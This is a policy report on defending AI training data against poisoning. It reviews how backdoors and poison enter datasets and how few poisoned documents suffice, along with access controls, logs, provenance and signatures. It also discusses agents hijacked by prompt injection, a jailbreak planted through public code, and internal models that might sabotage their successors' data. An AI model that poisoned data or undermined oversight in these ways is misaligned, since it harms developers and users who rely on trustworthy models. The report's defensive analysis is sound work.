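# Policy Instruments for Securing AI Training Data

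## What data poisoning is and where it enters

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on it misbehaves. The model may become worse at everything it does, or it may work normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then do what the attacker planned. Researchers were attacking small classifiers this way by 2012. Data poisoning became a policy issue later, when developers began training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and on datasets and models they obtain from one another.

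Governments and companies can try to reduce the risk through limits on who may change a dataset, records of where data came from, audits, disclosure, incident reporting and liability. How much each helps depends largely on where the bad data gets in and how much of it an attacker needs.

### How a model learns from data

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers in small steps so that the model's output better fits a set of examples, called the training data. These examples range from web text to human ratings of the model's answers.

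Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer collects text, most of it from the web, and trains the model by adjusting its parameters to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, which regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Nobody reads all of the text. Software filters out duplicates, spam and other low-quality pages, and the developer trains the model on the rest.

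Fine-tuning covers the later stages of training, which use smaller and more carefully chosen data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual sequence. The developer trains the pretrained model first on example conversations that show how to follow instructions, and then on human feedback, where people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Recent recipes often add a stage in which the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as coding problems, and training reinforces successful attempts.

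Anyone with a web browser can add to the raw material for pretraining, whereas usually only a company's staff and contractors handle its fine-tuning data. Many organisations skip pretraining and fine-tune someone else's base model, so they inherit whatever that model has already learned.

Text that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, such as a search result, does not change the model's parameters. False material in that text can also mislead users, but it is not training data, so controls on training data will not cover it.

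### Poisoning and backdoors

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from attacks that lower a model's overall performance, for instance by mislabelling examples. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters, a whole sentence or a style of writing. Without the trigger, the model performs as well as a clean one.

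If an AI system screens network traffic for intruders, poisoned training data could teach it to let through any traffic that carries a hidden mark. Ordinary tests would miss this because they do not contain the mark. The example comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme on such backdoors that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2019. The programme's teams found ways to detect some backdoors in finished models, but no way to remove one and be certain that the model was clean afterwards. This is a large part of the case for controlling training data.

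Poisoning can work without a trigger. If someone plants praise for a product in a model's training data, the model may favour that product in every conversation.

### Integrity, quality and confidentiality

Policy documents often conflate three properties of data that can fail separately. Data integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authority. Data quality is how accurate, complete and representative the data is for its purpose, whether or not anyone tampered with it. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data.

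Official definitions do not always separate secrecy from integrity. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partner agencies, adopts a definition of data security that covers "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". Its definition of integrity is also broad, and includes where the data came from and whether it follows an organisation's rules, as well as whether anyone has changed it unexpectedly.

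Confidentiality matters least of the three security properties for data poisoning, which depends far more on write access, the permission to add, change or delete data, than on permission to read it. A published copy of Wikipedia is not confidential, but it can be intact. Encrypting a dataset can keep outsiders from reading it, but does not remove poison that was in the files when they arrived. Leaks of training data are a real problem, above all for privacy, but they do not change what a model learns.

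Integrity and quality are harder to separate, because a failure of either can produce the same bad model. Suppose nearly every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass. A model trained on the collection may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. The data is poor, but it would pass a check for unauthorised changes because every photograph is genuine and nobody has altered the collection. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" Trojans (Trojan is their word for a backdoor) and note that an attacker could exploit them just like planted ones.

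Poisoned data can also look like ordinary, accurate text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the poison consisted of short remarks favouring one company over a rival on grounds such as reliability, comfort or cost. One pair was Citroën and Renault. Any one of these remarks could have come from a satisfied customer, and a fact-checker would have found little to correct. They were harmful because somebody had written them in bulk to tilt a model, and the models trained on them did lean towards the favoured company. A quality check that examines documents one at a time would find almost nothing wrong with them.

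### Five ways in

Attackers can reach training data by many routes. The five main routes differ in who tampers with the data and at what point.

Some image datasets contain only web addresses, with a caption or label for the image at each one, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses. When a domain expires because its owner stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and put different content at the old addresses. People who download the dataset after that get the new content instead of the images the curator saw when assembling it.

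Wikipedia regularly publishes complete copies of itself, and developers train on these snapshots instead of the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. A false edit timed to appear just before the copy is made therefore stays in the training data, even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later.

In the planted-pages case, the attacker publishes pages, or posts comments on other people's pages, and waits for crawlers that collect pretraining text to pick them up. This does not require exploiting an old address or a schedule. The attacker cannot know which pages will end up in any dataset, so they plant a large number of pages and comments.

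An employee can poison a dataset that the developer already holds, and an outsider can do the same through a hijacked account. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples or rate a model's answers are in a similar position, since their work goes directly into the training data. In its guidance, the NSA tells organisations to protect data against insiders and network intruders from the moment they take it in. Researchers have studied this route less than the web-based ones.

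In the supplier case, a developer obtains a dataset or base model that is already poisoned, with or without the supplier's knowledge. *Malice in Agentland*, a paper on AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools), covers both poisoned fine-tuning data and base models that already contain a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. Reese and colleagues judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

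The five cases differ in how they fit the definition of integrity, and this affects any regulatory response. Only the insider plainly changes data without authority. The buyer of an expired domain owns it lawfully and may put anything there, but the user then receives different content from what the curator saw. Wikipedia invites anyone to edit, and its snapshot is an accurate copy. A planted page is exactly what its author published. A supplier's tainted dataset may reach the customer unaltered. A rule that requires integrity only in the sense that stored data stays unchanged therefore directly addresses the insider case, and the others partly or not at all.

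### The price of access in 2023

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that attackers could get bad examples into a dataset, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether that assumption was realistic. The expired-domain and timed-edit cases come from their work.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten image datasets, some with hundreds of millions of entries, for images hosted on expired domains. In every dataset, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year. That share is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. To see whether anybody still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought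 a few of the expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy. In 60% of their trials, the model misclassified the picture they had targeted.

The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English-language Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. Most of the other language editions they studied were more exposed, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they did not expect anyone to reach these upper bounds in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast accounts can edit and bans abusers.

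These figures are historical, and $60 is not a current price. The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six then began to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. The work remains evidence that a person with little money and no inside access could choose what went into a dataset that others trusted.

Graf and colleagues have since quantified the planted-pages case for comments posted on other people's websites. They followed simulated comments through the steps that turn web pages into training data. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had a comment section. Some 72% of the comments placed there survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on any given page a roughly 0.13% chance of ending up in the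 training data. Even so, 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to a typical training corpus. The same analysis found that planting text through online advertisements would not work, because crawlers do not pick up their content.

### How much poison is enough

Poisoned data affects a model only if enough of it gets into the training set. Earlier experiments had expressed this amount as a share of the dataset, typically 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous quantity of text, and the quantity grows with every new generation of models, so the size of the dataset looked like a defence.

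Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this directly. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, as is common practice. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every configuration three times and varied the amount of clean text for the smaller sizes, training 72 models in total.

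They tried to make the models produce gibberish on seeing a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible breakdown. With 250 documents, models of every size showed rises above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The outcome hardly differed between models, even though the poisoned share of their training data varied more than twentyfold.

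In smaller experiments, the team resumed training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned data that made it switch from English to German on a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

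The figure of 250 documents should not be treated as a general threshold. It worked in this set-up, where 100 had failed and the researchers tested nothing in between. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and producing gibberish and switching languages are easy behaviours to learn. The pretraining experiments also stopped before any realistic fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the backdoor would have reached a finished product. Further training on clean data did gradually weaken the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

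Work in 2026 has extended the range of behaviours tested more than the size of the models, and 13 billion parameters still appears to be the largest scale of any published experiment of this kind. In the most worrying new study, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. All the later training was clean. On 92.7% of the test requests containing a certain kind of file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued a command to download and run an attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts. For the two smaller models the figures were 51.9% and 13.1%. On ordinary requests the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

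The backdoor survived a full course of fine-tuning, which answers one question that Souly and colleagues had left open. How many poisoned documents an attack needs is less settled than the headline suggests. A share of 0.1% meant about half a million poisoned documents here, and the attack was much weaker when its trigger was a rare string of characters. When the poison for that version was cut to 2,500 documents, the largest agent still issued the command, but on only 1.4% of the test requests and in a single training run. Making an agent take a harmful action may well require far more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish. And because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

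Evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that backdoors with more complex triggers are harder to train into a model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger consisted of up to ten strings that all had to be present. With nine strings, some training runs missed the target even after 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

The new studies disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with each increase in size. Graf and colleagues, whose poisoned data promoted one company over another, found that bigger models lost more of the effect during fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept around 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. One possible reason is that a preference appears in ordinary conversation, where clean fine-tuning can correct it, while a backdoor remains inactive during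 that training because its trigger never appears. Neither team tested this explanation. Both used models that are tiny by current standards, so any claim about how a frontier model would respond is an extrapolation.

### Why percentages mislead

If Souly and colleagues are even roughly right, a large quantity of good data does not protect against backdoors by diluting a small quantity of bad data. That would undermine the rule-maker's instinct to set a tolerance, which assumes such dilution. A tolerance might cap the percentage of a dataset that comes from unverified sources, or the number of bad records an auditor may find in a sample.

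A percentage limit on unverified text gets looser as models grow. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the experiment, a tolerance of 0.1% would have allowed 260 million tokens of unverified text, more than 600 times what the 250 documents contained. For a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, it would allow ten times as much, while an attacker would still need about the same number of documents. Larger datasets also draw on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to try to insert poisoned documents.

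Random sampling is unlikely to find the poisoned documents for the same reason. If the other documents in that training set were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them. A random sample of 10,000 would then have had less than a 2% chance of including even one poisoned document, and the inspector would still have had to recognise it.

A more useful measure is how many attempts an attacker needs to get a given number of documents into the dataset, and how much effort or money each attempt takes. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, getting 250 documents through would take comments on roughly 100,000 to a million web pages, which is feasible with automated posting. A filter that stopped 99 of every 100 poisoned comments that now survive would raise that number a hundredfold. Even an imperfect filter can therefore make an attack much harder, including when poisoned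 documents are a tiny share of the data. An insider with write access to the final dataset, however, would need to add only 250 documents, because none would be filtered out.

The percentage of data that is poisoned is still a useful measure when the harm is general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how a model's command of ordinary text declines as the poisoned share of its pretraining data rises. The results fit a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Because the damage depends on the poisoned share, someone who wants to make a model generally worse has to add more poisoned data as the dataset grows. Percentages are also useful for most questions of data quality, such as whether a group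 of people is under-represented, but they don't capture the risk of targeted, hidden misbehaviour.

### The record of real incidents

Nearly everything above comes from experiments. Few cases of actual poisoning have been publicly documented, and much of what is reported as poisoning is something else.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains in this way. They checked two datasets for websites that had changed both owners and images. In the smaller dataset, only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they found nothing malicious among the domains they examined. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

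The best-known episode involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. It was soon posting abuse as a result of its exchanges with hostile users, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. The episode shows that people will feed bad material to a system that learns from them in public, but it reveals little about backdoors because the damage was obvious at once. The same paper points out that troll farms put large amounts of false content on the web. Models may take in this content, but that is a risk and not a recorded case.

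Some people now try openly to poison models. Poison Fountain, a January 2026 project, supplies website owners with corrupted text to feed to crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, could not say how widely website owners would adopt it or whether AI companies would filter the text out. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that an online group once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries typically draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so this doesn't show that anyone had altered a model's training data.

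People can reasonably disagree about how reassuring the small number of recorded attacks is. Serious attacks may be rare because they are harder to carry out outside the laboratory, or because criminals have easier ways to get what they want. But attacks may also go unnoticed, because a successful backdoor is designed to leave no trace in normal use. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%, so a developer comparing these scores would have had no reason to investigate further and nothing to report.

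## Access privileges over training data

An access privilege is a permission that lets a person's or program's account perform a specific action on a specific resource. One account may be able to read a dataset, another to add records, and a third to overwrite or delete existing ones. Data poisoning depends on write access, which more people usually have than the dataset's permission list shows. For example, anyone who can edit the script that cleans the data can change every record that passes through it, and an administrator who can grant permissions can give themselves write access.

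### Rules written against theft

Most security advice for AI companies deals with theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) compares how well the field protects secrecy, integrity and availability. Outages immediately cost companies revenue, so market pressure is enough to protect availability. For secrecy, a RAND report covers how to protect model weights (the parameters of a trained model), but companies have only partly implemented it. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity.

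The known insider cases also involve theft more often than sabotage. Reese and colleagues describe US charges against a Google employee accused of stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China, and a lawsuit in which Yahoo accuses an engineer of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. Their only case of sabotage comes from a news report that an intern interfered with a model's training by altering code, and little is known about it.

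Controls against theft limit who can read a file and detect data leaving the organisation. They do not prevent or detect false labels entered by a labeller with a valid account.

The emphasis on secrecy also affects the reasons official guidance gives for its rules. In a draft on predictive AI, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tells organisations to give "users, services, models, and pipelines" the minimum rights they need. That is broad enough to cover datasets, but the stated purpose is to make the model available only to authorised people. NIST addressed training data more directly in 2024, when *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (*NIST SP 800-218A*), by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, extended the agency's advice for software producers to AI. One of the new tasks is to protect "all training, testing, fine-tuning, and aligning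 data from unauthorized access and modification", but the task doesn't specify who should be able to change which data. NIST plans more detailed controls for AI developers, but in October 2026 they were still only a proposal on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (a September 2026 executive order tells US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI).

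Read access matters in one case, that of the filtering rules, because a person who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned data that passes the filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which foreign operatives steal engineers' credentials only to study the filters, then plant text that will pass them in public code repositories. They therefore want developers to keep the filtering rules secret as well as protect them from tampering.

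### The controls and the evidence they leave

Least privilege means that each account gets only the access its task needs. Many people may need to read a finished dataset, a few to add to it, and almost nobody to overwrite it. The rule reduces the number of accounts an attacker could use, but it cannot stop somebody whose job is to write the data from misusing that access.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) suggests how much damage one write permission can do. Tabular foundation models predict an outcome for a new row of a table, such as a loan application, from labelled rows they read at prediction time. Alparslan took 30 public datasets, cut them to at most 2,400 rows of context, and overwrote a few rows with exact copies of the target row carrying the wrong label. One copy reversed 53% of previously correct predictions in one model and 65% in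 the other, and three copies reversed almost all. Performance on the remaining rows hardly changed. Rows read at prediction time are not training data, but Alparslan also trained conventional models on the same poisoned tables. A random forest almost always gave the wrong answer too, while a logistic regression hardly ever did. Alparslan recommends making the source table read-only for everyone who does not need to record cases, and restricting the programs that assemble the data just as tightly.

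Applying least privilege produces a dated list of permissions, which an outsider can compare with people's jobs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) proposes a template for reports to regulators that includes the criteria for access and the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level. Its example levels all concern access to the model (using it, fine-tuning it or reaching its weights), so a regulator worried about poisoning would also have to ask for the number of accounts that can change training data.

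Separate environments put collection, labelling and training in different systems with different permissions. Ordinary software companies keep their sensitive data in the live product and let developers test with made-up records. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software-security community, points out that AI reverses this, because models must learn from real data, which puts the valuable material in the development environment. If the training system accepts data only through a controlled channel, a hijacked labelling account cannot alter a dataset after it has been checked. The same barrier confines a malicious software library to the labelling system. An outsider can test the separation by asking the developer to attempt a forbidden write and checking that it fails.

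Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no single person can complete it. OWASP recommends that different people author, review and deploy human-feedback data and the reward functions used in fine-tuning. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to get a malicious change deployed. A record of who performed each step provides evidence that duties were separated, and it should never show the same account as both author and reviewer.

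Under second-person approval, a proposed change to a dataset waits until somebody else has accepted it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for any modification of training data. No reviewer can read a million records, however, and reading them might not help. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model acting as reviewer failed to pick out the attack's poisoned examples even when told exactly how it worked. Approval is more useful for questions a person can answer, such as where a batch came from, why it is larger than usual and what a new cleaning script does. An auditor can examine the approvals and should be suspicious of a reviewer who has never rejected a change. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-bad samples to see whether filters catch them, and the same test would work on reviewers.

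Short-lived credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove which account is acting) limit the damage if one is stolen. If credentials expire after a few hours, a key someone copied last month is useless, and so is one a departed contractor kept. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can still act while the employee is logged in. The system that issues credentials records how long each one lasts, so an outside reviewer can check whether any permanent keys remain.

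Tamper-evident logs make changes to data hard to hide, though they do not block them. A common design stores a hash hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁) beside each entry eᵢ, where H is a cryptographic hash function. Altering an old entry changes its hash and therefore every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the developer also needs to lodge the latest hash regularly with a party it does not control. The NSA recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed record of data changes so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. It also advises checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for a full investigation if the check fails. Of all these controls, a log whose hashes are lodged with an outside party gives outsiders the strongest evidence, because the developer cannot fabricate it later without detection. The log still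 shows only that an account made a change, not whether the change was honest.

Staff vetting can keep some people with a reason to do harm out of jobs with write access, though Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with excellent checks. Regular access reviews remove permissions that people have kept from old projects. Reviews also leave dated records of how many permissions were withdrawn, whereas an employer can lawfully share little about vetting beyond a description of the process and some totals. Delaney and colleagues would send most evidence about insiders to regulators in confidence, because a public account of a company's defences could guide the next insider.

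### One record on its way to a training run

Suppose a developer buys example conversations from a labelling contractor to fine-tune a banking assistant. A worker writes one record, which pairs a customer's question about a transfer with the answer the assistant should give. The table shows how that record is handled at a loosely run company and at the same company with the controls in place.

| Step | Who can change the record before the controls | Who can change it afterwards |
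|---|---|---|
| The worker writes it | The worker, colleagues on the project and anyone with a link to the shared file | The worker, until submission |
| The contractor reviews it and exports a batch | The worker, reviewers and project managers | Nobody directly; a reviewer can accept it or send it back |
| The batch reaches the developer | Anyone who can write to the shared storage | Nobody; the receiving program stores it in a form that cannot be overwritten |
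| The developer cleans and reformats it | Data engineers, the cleaning program, any AI agent using an engineer's login and anyone who can edit the program | The cleaning program, which writes a new copy and leaves the original alone; two engineers must agree to change the program |
| Researchers choose data for the run | Everyone on the research project | Nobody; one researcher proposes a selection and another approves it |
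| The training run reads it | Anyone who can write to the training store | Nobody; the run reads a frozen copy and stops if its hash differs from the approved one |

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays a Business Insider investigation which found that Scale AI, a large labelling contractor, had managed clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. For training data, the editable files were a worse problem than the leak, which was the main focus of news coverage. A stranger who rewrote a project's instructions could have changed what many honest labellers produced, without altering any records directly.

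With the controls in place, tampering with an answer after submission requires two people working together, a flaw in the software, or an administrator who can switch the controls off. A worker can still write a harmful answer, and if the reviewer misses it, every later step will leave it unchanged.

### AI agents with write access

Developers can now use AI agents to clean training data by removing duplicates and correcting labels, and to write synthetic examples or build tasks for training another model. These agents need write access to the training data, and often get it by running under an engineer's login.

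Delaney and colleagues write that an internal model could sabotage its successors by poisoning the synthetic pretraining data, practice environments or alignment data that it helps to produce. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that organisations in high-stakes settings, such as government agencies, treat models with authorised access as potential insiders. Both concerns are partly about models pursuing their own aims.

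An agent can be dangerous even without aims of its own. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and a model that reads the document follows them as if they came from its user. Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless to an isolated chatbot can be dangerous to an agent that can write to a database. An agent that cleans web data constantly reads text written by strangers. A planted page would normally add one bad document to a dataset, but if it took control of the agent, the agent could also change records from every other source.

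The remedy is to give the agent its own account, with fewer rights than the engineer who started it. The agent could read the raw data and submit proposed changes to a holding area. A simpler program would then apply only permitted kinds of change, up to a fixed number per run. An agent that can delete records but not write them cannot insert a backdoor, though it could still bias a dataset by removing one side of an argument. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions or the log of its actions. Natanzi and Tang list similar measures for agents in general, including narrow permissions, isolation, transaction logs and human approval.

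People cannot easily approve every change when an agent makes a million small edits. Companies may use another model to review them, but a second copy of the same model could share the first one's faults. Banerjee and Aarne propose research on systems in which independent models must agree before a high-stakes action. Until such systems have a track record, limits on what an agent can access offer firmer protection than assurances that it is being monitored.

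Delaney and colleagues suggest disclosures to outsiders that fit this problem well. A developer would state what its models can modify and with what level of privilege, whether they can increase their own access, and how much of the code they write enters production without human review. Where one model monitors another, the developer would also report what share of known bad actions the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms.

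### The five cases

Access controls most directly address insider threats. No filter removes what an insider adds to the final dataset, and fine-tuning data may be especially exposed. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check it less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate the threat from their own staff. Outsiders can influence fine-tuning data mainly where a company trains on users' ratings of its model's answers, so restricting write access blocks most ways to tamper with it.

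Access controls do not remove all insider risk. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence the people who review it. Requiring a second person's approval does little if the chief executive can waive the requirement, which is another reason to keep evidence of changes where the company cannot alter it. Well-resourced spies are even harder to stop. Delaney and colleagues cite a February 2026 risk report in which the AI company Anthropic acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made.

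When data comes from a supplier, the developer's access controls apply only after it arrives. They can stop later tampering but cannot remove poisoned data already in the delivery. A customer can ask about a supplier's access controls before buying, as OWASP advises, and can make them a condition of the contract. These steps reduce the risk that an intruder or rogue worker at the supplier will tamper with the product. They do not protect against a supplier that deliberately poisons its own product, and they do little for someone who downloads a free model from an unknown publisher.

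The other three cases involve data from the open web, where the public has write access. A developer cannot revoke a stranger's right to publish a page, edit Wikipedia or buy an expired domain. Banerjee and Aarne describe a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. They say this let users bypass the safeguards of its R1 model. They cite a report that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes partly from the person who carried out the attack. If their account is right, he needed only the permissions that an ordinary user of the site has.

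### Substitutes on the open web

For Wikipedia, a partial substitute for restricting access is to copy articles in random order, which the NSA suggests because it makes edits harder to time. Suppose that copying the whole site takes 24 hours and that a false edit survives for one hour. An attacker who knows when the copying program will reach an article can be almost sure of getting the edit into the snapshot. With a random order, the chance falls to about 1 in 24. Repeating the edit improves the attacker's odds but gives volunteers more chances to notice and ban the account.

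The NSA also suggests freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them before the snapshot is released. This works even if the attacker knows the schedule, but the data is slightly older and editors face some inconvenience. Neither method helps against an edit that reviewers accept. The NSA warns that subtle changes may look valid to a person and still affect a model. The mild product remarks in the computational propaganda experiment would be a good example.

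An allow-list restricts data collection to approved sources. NIST may add a control to its predictive-AI guidance that restricts inputs to trusted sources, and Natanzi and Tang recommend allow-lists for material that a model retrieves while answering. For training data, an allow-list excludes an attacker who sets up a thousand new websites, but not one who posts comments on an approved newspaper's site, because approval covers the whole site. Expired domains are a worse problem, because a domain can stay on the list after a stranger has bought it. Whoever maintains the list therefore needs to exclude comment sections and check for changes of ownership. The list itself also becomes a target, since adding one line to it can let in a whole site.

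The NSA calls choosing trusted domains for large web crawls "ad-hoc and insufficient" and prefers agreement between sources. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This suits widely copied facts and pictures but would discard most original writing, which appears in only one place. Developers usually remove duplicates, so they would need to count the copies first. An attacker could also use automated posting to create false agreement with little effort. Against planted pages, then, these substitutes mostly raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, by an amount that has not been measured.

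### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne favour strict controls but concede that many of these slow work enough to deter companies. Researchers try many versions of a dataset, and waiting for approval of each one would be maddening. A developer can avoid much of this delay by freezing the original, letting researchers alter private copies for small experiments, and requiring approval only for data that will train a model for release. Splitting knowledge of the filters between teams, which guards against insiders, is harder to do without disrupting work. Banerjee and Aarne expect it to reduce productivity and perhaps produce worse filters, which would let in more of the poisoned data that outsiders put on the web.

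Contributors to openly built datasets may be volunteers whom nobody has vetted or met. These projects can let anyone propose a change but allow only a few maintainers to accept it, as many open-source software projects do. However, this overloads the maintainers and makes their accounts attractive targets. The NSA goes further and advises organisations without the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until better systems of trust exist. If universities and small companies followed that advice, large-scale pretraining would become even more concentrated in a few rich firms.

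Curators can protect training data from tampering and still allow most outside scrutiny by publishing a fixed, read-only copy. Carlini and colleagues could measure the expired-domain problem because the lists of image addresses were public. A company that withholds its data for security also excludes people who might find poison in it. Privacy, copyright and commercial secrecy may be separate reasons to withhold a dataset, but a developer that cites poisoning should have to explain how secrecy helps prevent it. Developers do have a good reason to keep their filtering rules secret, since publishing them would help attackers evade them.

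## Provenance records, signatures and supplier certification

Limits on write access protect data that a developer already holds. Data from elsewhere may have passed through many parties, so the developer needs a provenance record that shows where it came from and who has changed it. Hashes and signatures make the record hard to forge, and a certificate or contract makes a named supplier answerable for it.

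### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the hash of the first. To check a file, the user computes its hash and compares it with the published one.

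This check fails if an attacker can replace the published hash along with the file, which is easy when both are on the same web page. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. To sign a file x, the publisher computes its hash H(x) and combines it with the private key to get a signature s. The user computes H(x) from the file they received, then runs a test on H(x), s and the public key. The test succeeds only if the file is unchanged and s came from the matching private key, so an attacker without that key cannot sign a substitute file.

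Users also need to know whose key they are relying on. Sigstore, a signing system from the software industry, ties each signature to an online identity. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the publisher logs in through an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The log shows who signed a file, but not which website later distributed it.

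A curator can cover a whole dataset with one signature by hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, warn that this is hard for datasets measured in petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and suggest signing the hashes of a sample of data blocks instead. Sampling would protect poorly against poisoning. If the sample covered 1% of the blocks and an attacker put 250 poisoned documents into one block, there would be a 99% chance that no recorded hash changed. Text is also compact enough that sampling may be unnecessary. The 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment take up roughly a terabyte, which a computer hashing one gigabyte a second would finish in about 17 minutes.

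A hash can reveal that a dataset differs from an approved version, but not who changed it or when. An append-only record, such as a tamper-evident log, keeps this history. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend that curators sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. If an engineer permanently crops an image, the cropped version becomes a new entry beside the old one.

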